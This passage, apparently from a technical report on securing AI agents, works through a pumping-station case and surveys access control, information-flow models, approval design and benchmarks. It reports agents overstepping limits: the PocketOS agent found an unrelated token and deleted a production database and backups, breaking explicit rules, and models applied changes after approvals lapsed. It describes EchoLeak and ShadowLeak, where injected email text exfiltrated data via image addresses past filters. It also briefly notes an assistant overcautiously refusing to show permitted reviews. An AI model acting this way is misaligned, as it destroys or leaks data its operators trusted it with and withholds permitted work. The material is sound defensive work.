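This works even if the model or the user's client behaves incorrectly. However, the policy relies on each tool's annotation to identify it as read-only, so a write tool mislabeled as read-only gets through, as it would in GitHub's read-only mode. The policy also blocks only the permission to call MCP tools. An agent with a shell and a suitable credential might be able to make the same change through the provider's ordinary interface, so the credential needs its own limits.

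### The operating system and the network

An operating system can protect files much as a database protects tables. If the agent's shell runs under an account that can write only to its workspace, the system blocks changes to other files, whichever program attempts them. Whoever sets up the account has to make sure it cannot gain further rights, for example by running commands as an administrator.

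Network barriers work best when they can block a connection completely. An ordinary firewall usually cannot allow database reads while blocking writes, because both travel over the same connection. The station's agent has to reach the ticket system and the asset database in the office, so the utility depends on permissions there. For the plant, the utility can use the unidirectional gateway, which blocks commands even if the agent's database role has too many permissions.

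### The PocketOS deletion

Limiting an agent's own credential is not enough if the agent can find a more powerful one. According to *Authorization Architectures*, a static API key works for anyone who has it, and the service receiving it cannot distinguish the intended program from any other. Some newer tokens work only if the sender also proves that it holds a particular cryptographic key, which makes stolen tokens harder to reuse. Companies can also issue short-lived credentials only when an agent needs them for a specific action, which leaves fewer permanent keys for the agent to find.

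On April 24, 2026, an AI agent used a credential it had found to delete the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, searched unrelated files and found an API token. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the database and all its volume-level backups with a single call to Railway, which hosted them.

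That token was almost certainly a Railway token, although Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key. Crane stated that the call went to Railway, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* describes a token that gave access through Railway's API. According to The Verge, the company had not realized that the token allowed this kind of access.

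Some other details are less certain. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday, April 25, but that Friday was April 24, the date Hackread gives. The Verge cautions that part of the story comes from the agent's own explanation, which may be unreliable. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that in this explanation, the agent admitted guessing and breaking explicit rules against destructive actions. Railway later said it had recovered the data, and it added a delay before deletions take effect.

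If the agent's explanation is accurate, PocketOS had a rule in the prompt that failed. A shorter list of tools would have made little difference as long as the agent could read files and send requests to outside services. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the damage, because Railway would have refused the call. Keeping backups where the token could not reach them would have made recovery simpler, though it would not have prevented the deletion. The agent's response to an obstacle also resembles the behavior Yang and colleagues measured, except that here the agent found the extra access itself.

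### An acceptance test for the pumping station

Before the agent goes into service, the utility should test whether the agent can write to any system it should only read. The agent may write to its workspace, its drafts and the operator's message display. Separate software should hold the credential for submitting approved work orders, and the agent should not be able to access that credential. The test has five steps.

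1. List every credential the agent can reach. The auditor starts with the ones the utility issued, then searches the agent's server for others in configuration files, scripts, environment variables and shared folders. The search should also cover what the tools return, since a contractor may have pasted a password into a ticket. The PocketOS token was in a file that had nothing to do with the agent's task.

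2. List the writes that each credential might allow. The auditor finds out which systems accept the credential and what those systems can change. This includes operations that nobody expects the agent to use, such as creating an account or deleting a backup.

3. Attempt each write directly from the agent's server. The auditor uses ordinary database and network software, without the model or its tools. Asking the agent to make the change would test only whether it refused on that occasion. The attempts should use test records or offline copies of the equipment, since even harmless-looking messages have disrupted live plants.

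4. Check what refused the write. A pass requires a refusal by the target system, or by a network barrier that the agent cannot change. An error from the tool server does not count, because the next flaw in that server could remove it. The auditor should also confirm that the credential can still read what it is supposed to read. Otherwise, an expired password would pass the test.

5. Repeat the test after changes. A new tool, a software update, a new credential or a change to a role's permissions can all open a write path.

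The auditor's list for the station might begin like this:

| Access | Attempted write | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Role for the history copy | Change a motor temperature in a test table | The database refuses permission |
| Account for the ticket system | Close a test ticket | The ticket system refuses permission |
| Role for the asset database | Change a test pump's rated temperature | The database refuses permission |
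| Account that runs the shell | Save a file outside the workspace | The operating system refuses permission |
| Engineer's old password, found in a script | Log in and edit a test record | The login fails because the utility has revoked the password |
| Network connection, with no credential | Contact an offline controller placed on the plant side of the gateway | No connection |

The last row covers devices that accept commands without any login, which a list of credentials would miss.

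If a write succeeds, the auditor should have the permission or credential removed, then repeat the attempt. Adding a sentence to the prompt would not change the result, because the test does not involve the model. Suppose the engineer's old password still works and can edit alarm thresholds. An agent that followed the contractor's ticket could use the password to raise the threshold for Pump 2, even though the utility had removed the agent's tool for doing so.

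## When reading is enough to cause harm

An agent that passes the acceptance test can't write to the systems it should only read, but it can still put what it reads into a web address or a draft, and what it reads can affect what it proposes months later. Each step uses a permission that someone granted deliberately, so an auditor who reviews permissions one at a time won't notice what they allow in combination. Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly for military computers, and much of their work applies to agents.

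### Rules against leaks

In the 1970s, Bell and LaPadula wrote rules to stop secrets from leaking out of shared military computers. Every file has a classification, and every user and program has a clearance. As McLean explains in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), a table of permissions applies as usual, along with two further rules:

1. A program may read a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.
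2. A program working at one level may not write to a file at a lower level.

The second rule covers a program with a valid clearance that nobody can fully trust, since it could copy a secret file into a public one. Suppose the station's sensor history is confidential. An agent that has read it may save a draft in a confidential folder but may not fetch a public web page, because outsiders can see the address it requests.

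McLean describes this rule as stopping a program from having both kinds of access at once. An agent keeps what it reads in its prompt, so for an agent the ban has to last until the session ends. The agent could still fetch a manual first and then read the sensor history, because the manual's address would contain nothing confidential.

Bell and LaPadula exempted "trusted subjects" from the second rule because some programs have to release information. The utility might exempt a program that publishes a fixed monthly report on water quality, but not an agent that text in a contractor's ticket could redirect.

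They also proved that a system stays secure if it starts secure and makes only permitted changes. McLean showed how little this establishes by reversing the second rule, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proving the same theorem for the altered rules. Likewise, a proof that a defense for agents enforces its policy doesn't show that the policy itself is secure.

### Rules against corruption

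The Biba model, also from the 1970s, reverses both rules to protect integrity. In its strict form, a program may not read material less trusted than itself or write to anything that requires more trust than it has. An agent that can change a pump setpoint is therefore barred from opening a contractor's ticket. Two looser versions allow the reading, but each handles it differently.

| Version | What happens with a contractor's ticket | Drawback |
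|---|---|---|
| Strict | An agent with pump tools may not open it | The agent can't use what the contractor knows |
| Low-water mark | The agent may open it, but drops to its level and loses the pump tools | One ticket can end the job |
| Ring | The agent may open it and keeps the pump tools | The agent has to check for itself what it reads |

An agent with a fixed set of tools runs under the ring version. That was reasonable for conventional programs because a reviewer could inspect their input checks, but an agent has no fixed program to inspect.

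The low-water mark is an early form of the tainted session. Its disadvantage was clear from the beginning, since a program could lock itself out of files it needed and would have to restart to regain access. An agent that reads a ticket in its first minute has the same problem for the rest of the session.

When the two models are combined, an agent that has read both the confidential sensor history and an untrusted ticket may write only to places that outsiders cannot access and nobody relies on, such as its own workspace.

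### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a definition of security that doesn't depend on files or permissions. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a plain version, in which one group doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group later sees. Rushby writes the condition as:

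test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

Here α is a sequence of actions, a is a final action whose result someone observes, and dom(a) is the group that performs it. The purge function deletes from α every action by groups that must not affect the observer. The system is secure if, for every possible sequence, the observer gets the same result with and without those actions.

At the pumping station, an auditor could replay a week of activity with the contractors' tickets deleted and see whether the agent proposed the same setpoints. This comparison can reveal influence that a search for copied text would miss, such as a proposal that follows a ticket's advice without repeating its wording. But Rushby's definition assumes a machine that always responds the same way to the same inputs. A language model may not, so the auditor would need to compare many runs, and even then could not test every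 sequence of inputs.

The utility also wants tickets to have some influence, since a newly replaced bearing may be a good reason to run Pump 2 gently for a few days. Rushby mainly studies policies that allow influence only through a named intermediary. In one example, an encryption controller has a private side and a network side, and data may pass between them only through the encryption unit or, for address headers, through a bypass. An equivalent policy at the station would let a ticket affect a setpoint only through whoever checks the proposed change. Rushby treats what the intermediary must do as a separate problem.

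### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson noted that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its results, while a leak usually leaves none. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | An agent's equivalent |
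|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the owner reads later | A note in persistent memory |
| Legitimate | The bill for the service, with data encoded in the amount | The address of a web page it needs |
| Covert | The program's effect on the computer's speed | The timing of its queries |

Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must not keep memory between calls, and any program it calls must be trusted or also confined. The customer decides what goes into legitimate channels. For a web tool, this means the user or an approved list supplies the address, and the agent can't compose one.

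Covert channels are harder to close. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing the covert ones would slow it unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much each channel could carry.

### The outward chain

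Suppose the utility had kept the web tool from the agent's first installation. The station's readings could then leave in four steps:

1. A contractor's ticket includes text asking the reader to look up a service bulletin and add the pump's recent readings to the address, so that the site can find the right page.
2. The agent reads the ticket.
3. The agent reads the sensor history.
4. The agent requests the address. The site returns an ordinary page and keeps the address in its log.

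The agent has permission for every step, although nobody gave it permission to send the sensor history to a stranger.

An address can hold a lot of data. If it has n characters drawn from k symbols, it can carry n × log₂ k bits. With 64 symbols, each character carries 6 bits, so 100 characters carry 600 bits. A pressure reading with 1,024 possible values takes 10 bits, so one such address could hold 60 readings, or two and a half days of hourly data. A 256-bit cryptographic key takes only 43 characters, so an address could easily hold one that the agent came across.

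Restricting an agent to a list of approved pages reduces how much it can leak through its requests but doesn't prevent leaks. An agent that can choose among 1,024 approved pages can send 10 bits with each request, so it could reveal the key in 26 requests to anyone who can see which pages it fetches. At the station, the manuals are stored locally, so no outside site receives the agent's requests.

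### EchoLeak

A similar leak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw, which researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. Copilot mainly read data and couldn't send email on its own. But an outsider could send the employee an email containing instructions, and Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents when the employee later asked a question. Following the instructions, Copilot would put internal data in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would then load the image automatically, sending the data out without the employee clicking anything.

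Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, another for outside links, and a list of sites from which images could load. The researchers got past all three. They got past the list through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. A list of approved sites therefore can't block access to other sites if any service on it will fetch them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May 2025, before the researchers published it in June, and reported no known exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection that could take data out of an AI system in commercial use, though the evidence is a demonstration rather than an actual theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it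 7.5.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email led ChatGPT's research agent to search a connected inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the service's computers, so a company watching its employees' browsers and its network might not have seen it.

These cases suggest a second route by which data could leave the pumping station. The agent's drafts appear on the maintenance planner's screen. If the program that displays them loads images, a draft can send out readings even though the agent has no web tool. Displaying drafts as plain text, without images or links, closes that route.

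### The inward chain

Text can also travel from an outsider to the equipment. Suppose the station normally runs at 6 bar.

1. In March, a contractor notes in a ticket that Pump 2 should run at 7 bar now that it has a new bearing.
2. The agent reads the ticket and drafts a repair summary that includes the recommended pressure.
3. The maintenance planner accepts the summary and copies it into the asset database.
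4. In June, the shift operator asks the agent to draft a new setpoint for Pump 2. The agent queries the asset database and proposes 7 bar.

The June session is not tainted under the utility's classification, because only employees can edit the asset database. The operator sees a proposal that matches the utility's own records. The contractor had no access to the database or the pump and may simply have made a mistake.

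Closing every outward route would not affect this chain, since nothing leaves the station. A low-water mark would help only if the database record kept the ticket's low level. One variant of the Biba model does lower the level of whatever a program writes. Anyone who reads the record can then see that the value came from an untrusted source, although the bad value still enters the database.

### The lethal trifecta

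In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent the three things that make the outward chain possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can supply the content can then get the agent to read the data and send it out. The station's agent had all three when the utility first installed it.

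Willison points out that almost any tool can supply the third element, including one that only loads images or offers a link for the user to click. A single server can also provide all three. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone could file, read private code, and publish changes containing that code. More often, users combine several servers that together provide all three. Model Context Protocol's maintainers cite a demonstration that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code.

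Vendors sell filters that they claim catch, for example, 95% of attacks. Willison considers that a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison advises users who mix tools to avoid the combination altogether.

### The Rule of Two

The trifecta concerns theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that follows a stranger's text and damages something. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to both. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

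- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't continue in a fresh session, the agent needs supervision, such as a person's approval. Applied to the pumping station, the rule allows three designs:

| Properties | What the agent does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
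| A and B | Reads tickets and sensor history, and proposes changes for a person to approve | Acting alone |
| A and C | Searches the web and fills in forms, with no access to the station's data or equipment | Diagnosing the station's faults |
| B and C | Reads sensors and adjusts a setpoint, but never opens a ticket or a web page | Anything contractors or manufacturers write |

Meta also allows an agent to switch designs during a session. It could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal data. Bell and LaPadula's second rule would permit this order. However, the web text stays in the prompt and can still distort the agent's answer. Meta lists misinformation in the answer among the lesser harms that its own rule doesn't address.

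The inward chain exposes a gap in any rule applied session by session. In March the agent had properties A and B. In June it had B, and it would also have had C if the operator had let it apply the change. Neither session would have had all three, but the contractor's text would still have affected the pump. The utility can close this gap only by treating stored text as untrusted whenever an outsider may have contributed to it.

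### A leak with no attacker

An agent can expose data with only property B. Evil Martians, a software consultancy, has an internal assistant called Ocean that answers staff questions by querying the company's database. Platonov and Turner (2026) explain in *Access control for AI agents on Rails* that Ocean could run any single `SELECT` query but couldn't change anything. Everyone at the company could already see most of the data. Then the company moved its peer reviews into the same database, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them.

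The team tested this on demonstration data by asking Ocean for all active review assignments, with the feedback and scores. Ocean returned them and added the reviewers' names, which the request hadn't mentioned. The test involved no prompt injection. Platonov and Turner describe Ocean as a confused deputy because it answered an employee's question using the application's access to the database instead of the employee's own.

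The developers kept free-form queries because staff valued being able to ask questions that nobody had anticipated. But they had each table's access policy state which rows Ocean could use for the current user and which columns it could show. Free-form queries now work only on tables whose policy opens every row and column. For tables with a stricter policy, Ocean has to use a more limited tool that applies it, and tables with no stated policy are unavailable. When the team repeated the test, Ocean returned two assignments and none of the feedback or scores.

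With the fix, a question that once took a single query can take six tool calls. Ocean also became too cautious for a time and refused to show any reviews when someone asked for "all" of them. The developers corrected this by explaining in the prompt that "all" means everything the user is allowed to see. This made Ocean more useful without changing what it could reveal, which the policy still determined.

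The station's ticket system could have the same problem. It might hold a note about a technician's injury that only the safety manager may open. If the agent reads tickets through its own account, the note could appear in an answer to anyone who asks about Pump 2. Platonov and Turner suggest asking whose permissions apply when the assistant runs a query. The acceptance test doesn't cover this because it checks only that the agent's accounts can't write.

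### Tracking taint through a session

Software outside the model can enforce the older rules by attaching labels to data. At the station it would work like this:

1. The utility gives each tool's output two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether an outsider could have written it.
2. When an output enters the prompt, the software combines its labels with those of everything already there.
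3. Before each tool call, the software compares the combined labels with what that call requires.
4. If they don't meet the requirement, it refuses the call or asks a person.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine the first kind of label. Each piece of data has a set of permitted readers, and a mixture may go only to people who appear in every set. If the planner, operator and manager may read the sensor history, and the planner and a contractor may read a ticket, only the planner may receive an answer based on both. For the second kind of label, a single untrusted item makes the whole mixture untrusted.

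The model can't override the result, because it plays no part in the comparison. But the labels cover the whole prompt, so they become stricter with every item the agent reads. If the agent opens one ticket and later tries to submit an unrelated work order, the software will still refuse or ask for approval. Too many of these requests can tire the people who answer them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the main model

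Labels stay less strict if untrusted text never enters the main prompt. Willison proposed a two-model design in which the model that chooses tools doesn't read outside material. Suppose the maintenance planner asks which part the contractor replaced on Pump 2 and wants a matching work order.

1. The main model receives the request and calls the ticket tool.
2. Software stores the ticket's text and gives the main model only a name for it, such as "ticket 1".
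3. The main model asks a second, quarantined model which part "ticket 1" mentions. The quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.
4. Software restricts the answer to "bearing", "seal", "motor" or "none".
5. The main model receives "bearing" and drafts the work order. If the draft should quote the ticket, the main model refers to "ticket 1" and the software inserts the text.

The quarantined model can only choose among four answers, so its reply carries at most 2 bits. The contractor can lie about the part and influence which of four drafts the agent writes, but can't slip in an instruction to raise an alarm threshold. If the model could reply with a paragraph, it might pass that instruction along.

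FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines this design with labels. It hides a tool's output only if the output would make the prompt's labels stricter, so the main model can read trusted material directly. The labels also record each value's type, which lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted ticket but reject free text from the same source.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates the plan from the data more completely. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the model first writes a short program to carry out the user's request, which security software can then analyze like any other code. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks labels on its data. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), each label records which sources have tainted a value and which components may read it. A contractor's ticket can supply a value for the program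 to use, but can't add a step to it.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) identifies two limits of CaMeL. Its programs must use a restricted form of Python in which they can't define their own functions, and its labels disappear once a value enters the model's conversation, for example in a summary. The paper's system, TACIT, checks the code before it runs and keeps confidential data in a wrapper, so the agent never holds the readable text. Code that processes the wrapped data can't print it, save it or send it over a network.

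Some tasks don't suit a hidden or fixed plan. Costa and colleagues call a task "data independent" if one sequence of tool calls, with one final response, solves it whatever the data is. Copying last night's alarm log into a report nearly qualifies if the main model doesn't have to comment on the alarms. "Do whatever today's tickets require" is data dependent, because the tickets determine the actions. A main model that can't look inside its stored values can complete only data-independent tasks. It can complete more if it can question a quarantined model, but a user who asks it to follow the tickets' instructions is still trusting whoever wrote them.

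### What the defenses cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks with prompt injection attacks. With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. When the policy checks were off, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tried, including FIDES, so hiding the data was not enough by itself.

With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more on OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, a loss due to the extra machinery alone, since no policy was refusing calls. The larger gain on o1 suggests that stronger models handle hidden data better, though two models are not much evidence. "Every attack" refers only to the attacks in one benchmark, under policies that suited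 its tasks. As with McLean's reversed rule, a badly chosen policy would let attacks through even if the software enforced it perfectly.

Labels can miss some kinds of influence. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish three:

| Kind of influence | How it would look at the pumping station |
|---|---|
| Explicit | The agent rewrites a ticket's advice in its own words and puts it in a work order |
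| Implicit | A ticket leads the agent to choose a different tool, and none of its text appears in the call |
| Across sessions | The agent stores a ticket's advice in March and uses it in June |

Their system, NeuroTaint, reads the full log of an agent's work afterwards and traces which source influenced which action. To find explicit influence, it compares meanings as well as words. It tests for implicit influence by removing or altering the suspect text and checking whether the agent would still have acted the same way, which is close to Rushby's purge. It also stores the labels with anything the agent saves, so it can connect a later session to an earlier one. NeuroTaint would detect the inward chain if the log included the planner's copying.

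On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real influences, and 92.1% of those it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modeled on FIDES. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the three kinds of influence their system targets, so the comparison probably favors it. NeuroTaint also reports a problem only after the agent has acted, while FIDES can block the action. An auditor could use NeuroTaint to review a month of the agent's work, but it wouldn't stop a wrong setpoint from reaching Pump 2.

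Researchers haven't settled when it is safe to relax a label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled rules for doing so, along with simpler ways to track data. For now, many systems leave the decision to a person.

### Permissions that add up across agents

A utility might try to avoid these problems by dividing the work among agents. Suppose it adds a records agent, which reads contractors' tickets and updates the asset database, and a setpoint agent, which reads the database and live pressure readings and adjusts Pump 2 within limits. Each looks acceptable on its own, because the records agent can't control a pump and the setpoint agent never opens a ticket. But together they complete the inward chain without involving the planner or the operator.

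In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to detect such combinations. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write to something that V can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way even if one agent only gives orders, because text in the other's reply can influence it. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach through these links, so by this measure the records agent can change a setpoint.

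In a large company, nearly everything might be connected to everything else, so Parisel keeps only the links that span a large enough distance. The distance between two actions is:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the organization that contains both systems, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the systems. If the utility's office and plant are both at depth 1, two office systems are 2⁻³ = 0.125 apart before adjusting for sensitivity, while an office system and a plant system are 2⁻¹ = 0.5 apart. Sensitivity can at most double the distance between two office systems, to 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep every link between the office and the plant and discard every link within the office.

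For a link through a shared system, the method uses the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. The records agent writes to the asset database in the office, and the setpoint agent reads pressures in the plant, so the distance is at least 0.5 and the method keeps the link.

However, the formula does not account for what V can write in this case. If the setpoint agent read only the asset database, the largest distance would be zero, from the database to itself. Any threshold above zero would discard the link, even though the setpoint agent could still change the pressure. Parisel leaves interactions at a shared system to local controls, but a utility with few agents can keep every link by setting the threshold to zero.

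A link means that one agent's permissions allow it to influence another, not that it has done so. The map can also be incomplete, because agents that operators believed were isolated have found shared channels and communicated through them.

### Finding the paths on a permission graph

A utility the size of the station's owner can do this analysis on a single sheet of paper.

1. Draw a point for every agent, person, data store, outside site and piece of equipment.
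2. Draw an arrow wherever information can move. If the agent can read tickets, the arrow runs from the tickets to the agent. If it can save drafts, an arrow runs from the agent to the drafts. Include software that acts automatically, such as a screen that loads images, and people who copy text from one system to another.
3. Mark the points where untrusted text enters, where private data is stored, and where harm could occur.
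4. Follow the arrows from private data to every outsider they reach, and from untrusted text to every piece of equipment.
5. For each path, remove an arrow or find something outside the model that limits what can pass along it.

The arrows should come from the permissions that the acceptance test confirmed, because the tool list may omit some. For the station, including the web tool from the first installation and the two additional agents, the main paths would be:

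| Path | Possible harm | What breaks or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor history → agent → web address → outside site | Readings leak | Stored manuals in place of the web tool |
| Sensor history → agent → draft → image on the planner's screen → outside site | Readings leak | Plain-text display |
| Sensor history → agent → shell → outside site | Readings leak | A workspace with no network connection |
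| Restricted ticket → agent → answer → wrong employee | Private details leak | Ticket access that follows the employee's own permissions |
| Contractor → ticket → records agent → asset database → setpoint agent → Pump 2 | Wrong pressure | A setpoint agent that reads only sensors |
| Contractor → ticket → agent → draft → operator → Pump 2 | Wrong pressure | A check on the proposed change |

The graph shows only what the permissions allow, so it will include paths that nobody ever uses. It becomes outdated whenever someone adds a tool, an agent or a shared folder, so the auditor should redraw it each time the acceptance test is due.

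The utility can break the first five paths without losing much. It needs to keep the last one, because contractors sometimes know things about Pump 2 that the sensors don't show. Removing an arrow from that path would also stop the agent from using that knowledge, so the utility has to rely for protection on how it checks the draft before anyone applies it.

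## Building the path for changes

The agent's drafts can carry a contractor's mistake all the way to Pump 2, so the utility needs a check on each proposed change before it reaches the equipment. Accountants have long handled a similar risk through separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. The station can divide a change among three parties:

1. The agent investigates and fills in a change request, a structured description of one proposed change. It has no write access.
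2. A checker compares the request with evidence that it obtains for itself, then approves or refuses it.
3. A writer applies the approved request. It is a short conventional program with no language model in it, and it holds the only write credential on this path.

Work orders, at level 4, already need this path. The planner checks each request, and a writer in the office enters it. For setpoints, at level 3, the shift operator both checks the request and enters the value. If the managers moved setpoints to level 4, the operator would only have to approve the request, but the writer would run inside the plant, and the utility would have to open an inward connection beside the unidirectional gateway. This would reduce the gateway's protection, though less if the connection could carry only change requests in a fixed form.

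### Why the request has fixed fields

A request to raise the pressure at Pump 2 might look like the one below. The controller stores the setpoint as a percentage of a 12-bar range, so the usual 6 bar is 50%.

| Field | Example | What the writer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 4127 | A number it has not seen before |
| Equipment | Pump 2 | One of the station's pumps |
| Operation | Set pressure | An operation on a short list |
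| Current value | 50% | The value the controller holds now |
| New value | 55% | 40% to 70% |
| Evidence | Pump 2 outlet pressure, 06:00 to 12:00 | A known sensor and a time range |
| Reason | A sentence or two from the agent | Anything, because the writer ignores it |

The writer can check every field it uses without interpreting natural language, much as a Modbus filter checks a function code. A contractor's note can still influence the number in the request, but it can't add a second command or equipment that isn't on the list.

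The operation should describe the purpose of the change. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Write Safety*, recommends commands such as "cancel subscription" over "set status", so that the system that owns the data can apply its own rules. Zava also points out that a command can satisfy those rules and still fall outside the agent's assigned task. For example, the writer can confirm that a pressure of 55% is permitted, but only the checker can judge whether anyone wanted the pressure changed.

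Fixed fields also help whoever approves the request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as automated approvers. In one case, a user had asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an attacker's address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, but all 15 refused when they saw a card that separate software had built from the actual call.

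The approvers in that test caught 30% of all attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test materials contained placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%. The approvers were all models, so the results do not show how people would do.

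Free-text confirmation can hide even a large difference between two actions. Kodathala and colleagues sent two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000, through the confirmation feature of a Model Context Protocol development kit. The server wrote the same message for both, so the approval requests were identical, and both payments went through.

### Tying approval to exact values

If the operator approves only "a pressure change at Pump 2", the agent could request 55% before the approval and send 70% afterwards. The approval therefore has to cover the exact equipment, operation and value. The writer stores the request and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any character of the request changes. The approval includes that digest, and the writer executes only the stored request. Kodathala and colleagues note that European payment rules set a precedent. The code a customer enters is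 valid only for a specific amount and payee.

Many agent products don't ensure that the action they execute is the one that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them, after the approval, another party or program could still change what the agent executed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the user couldn't see. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, one product would still run an approved script after someone had rewritten it.

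Approvals should also expire, because demand for water changes through the day and a pressure that made sense at 6 a.m. may be wrong by noon. But a time limit alone isn't enough, since an approval can still be valid after the job is finished, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out. The writer should therefore check at the moment of writing that the conditions behind the approval still hold. The request includes the current value so that the writer can make this check. Suppose the operator approves two requests while the setpoint is 50%, one for 55% and one for 54%. Once the writer has applied the first, the setpoint no longer matches the 50% recorded in the second, so the writer refuses it.

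Agents can't be relied on to make this check themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. Their instructions were to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. With no signal that anything had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In some runs the models had no way to see that the approval or fact had changed, but GPT-5.6 Sol also went ahead in 8 of the 14 runs where its tools could have revealed the problem. A prompt notice cut the totals to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A service that rechecked the approval as it made the write allowed no unauthorized changes, whatever the model did.

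### Keeping the approval out of the agent's hands

An approval adds no protection if the agent can produce it. The security company Zscaler has an MCP server that lets agents manage a customer's network security and requires confirmation for every deletion. Zscaler's *Write Operations* describes two ways to get that confirmation. If the user's software can display a prompt, a person answers it and the agent never handles the approval. Otherwise, the server gives the agent a token, and the agent is supposed to ask the person before repeating the call with the token attached.

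The token is otherwise well designed. It covers the tool's name and every parameter, works once, and expires after 300 seconds by default. But Zscaler warns that it doesn't by itself protect against prompt injection, because an agent following an attacker's text also receives the token and can use it immediately without asking anyone. At the pumping station, the operator's approval should go straight from the control room to the writer. The agent needs only the request number to check whether the change went through.

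Each approval should cover one attempt, even if it fails. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, treats a permit as used even if the tool fails. This is inconvenient when a brief network fault forces the operator to approve again, but a call that returns an error may already have taken effect.

The select-before-operate exchange in DNP3 also ties a command to exact values and a time limit, but the control center sends both messages. On the station's new path, the agent sends the request and the operator sends the approval, so an attacker would have to mislead or take over both.

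### PostgresAI's test on live databases

The most detailed test of such an arrangement comes from databases. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (November 2026) first measured what happens when frontier models change a live database on their own. Each test cluster had two PostgreSQL 18.7 servers, a primary that accepts changes and a second that copies them. Other programs kept using the database while the model worked.

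The models acting alone caused 13 measured harms. Their commands were usually valid, and the trouble came from the state of the running system. For example, a change to a table's structure may have to wait for a slow report to finish, and every later query on that table then waits behind the change. Capable models made such mistakes too. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score, but in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated requirement that the database not restart. Three attempts broke a live primary. The other two stopped in rehearsal, but only because a threshold the model had set was exceeded.

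PostgresAI then proposed a division among three roles:

| Role | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | A language model | Investigates, drafts a change request and rehearses it on a copy of the cluster |
| Auditor | A separate language model | Reviews the request and the measurements from the copy, then approves it, rejects it or sends it back |
| Actor | A conventional program | Runs the rehearsal steps, and applies approved steps to the live database |

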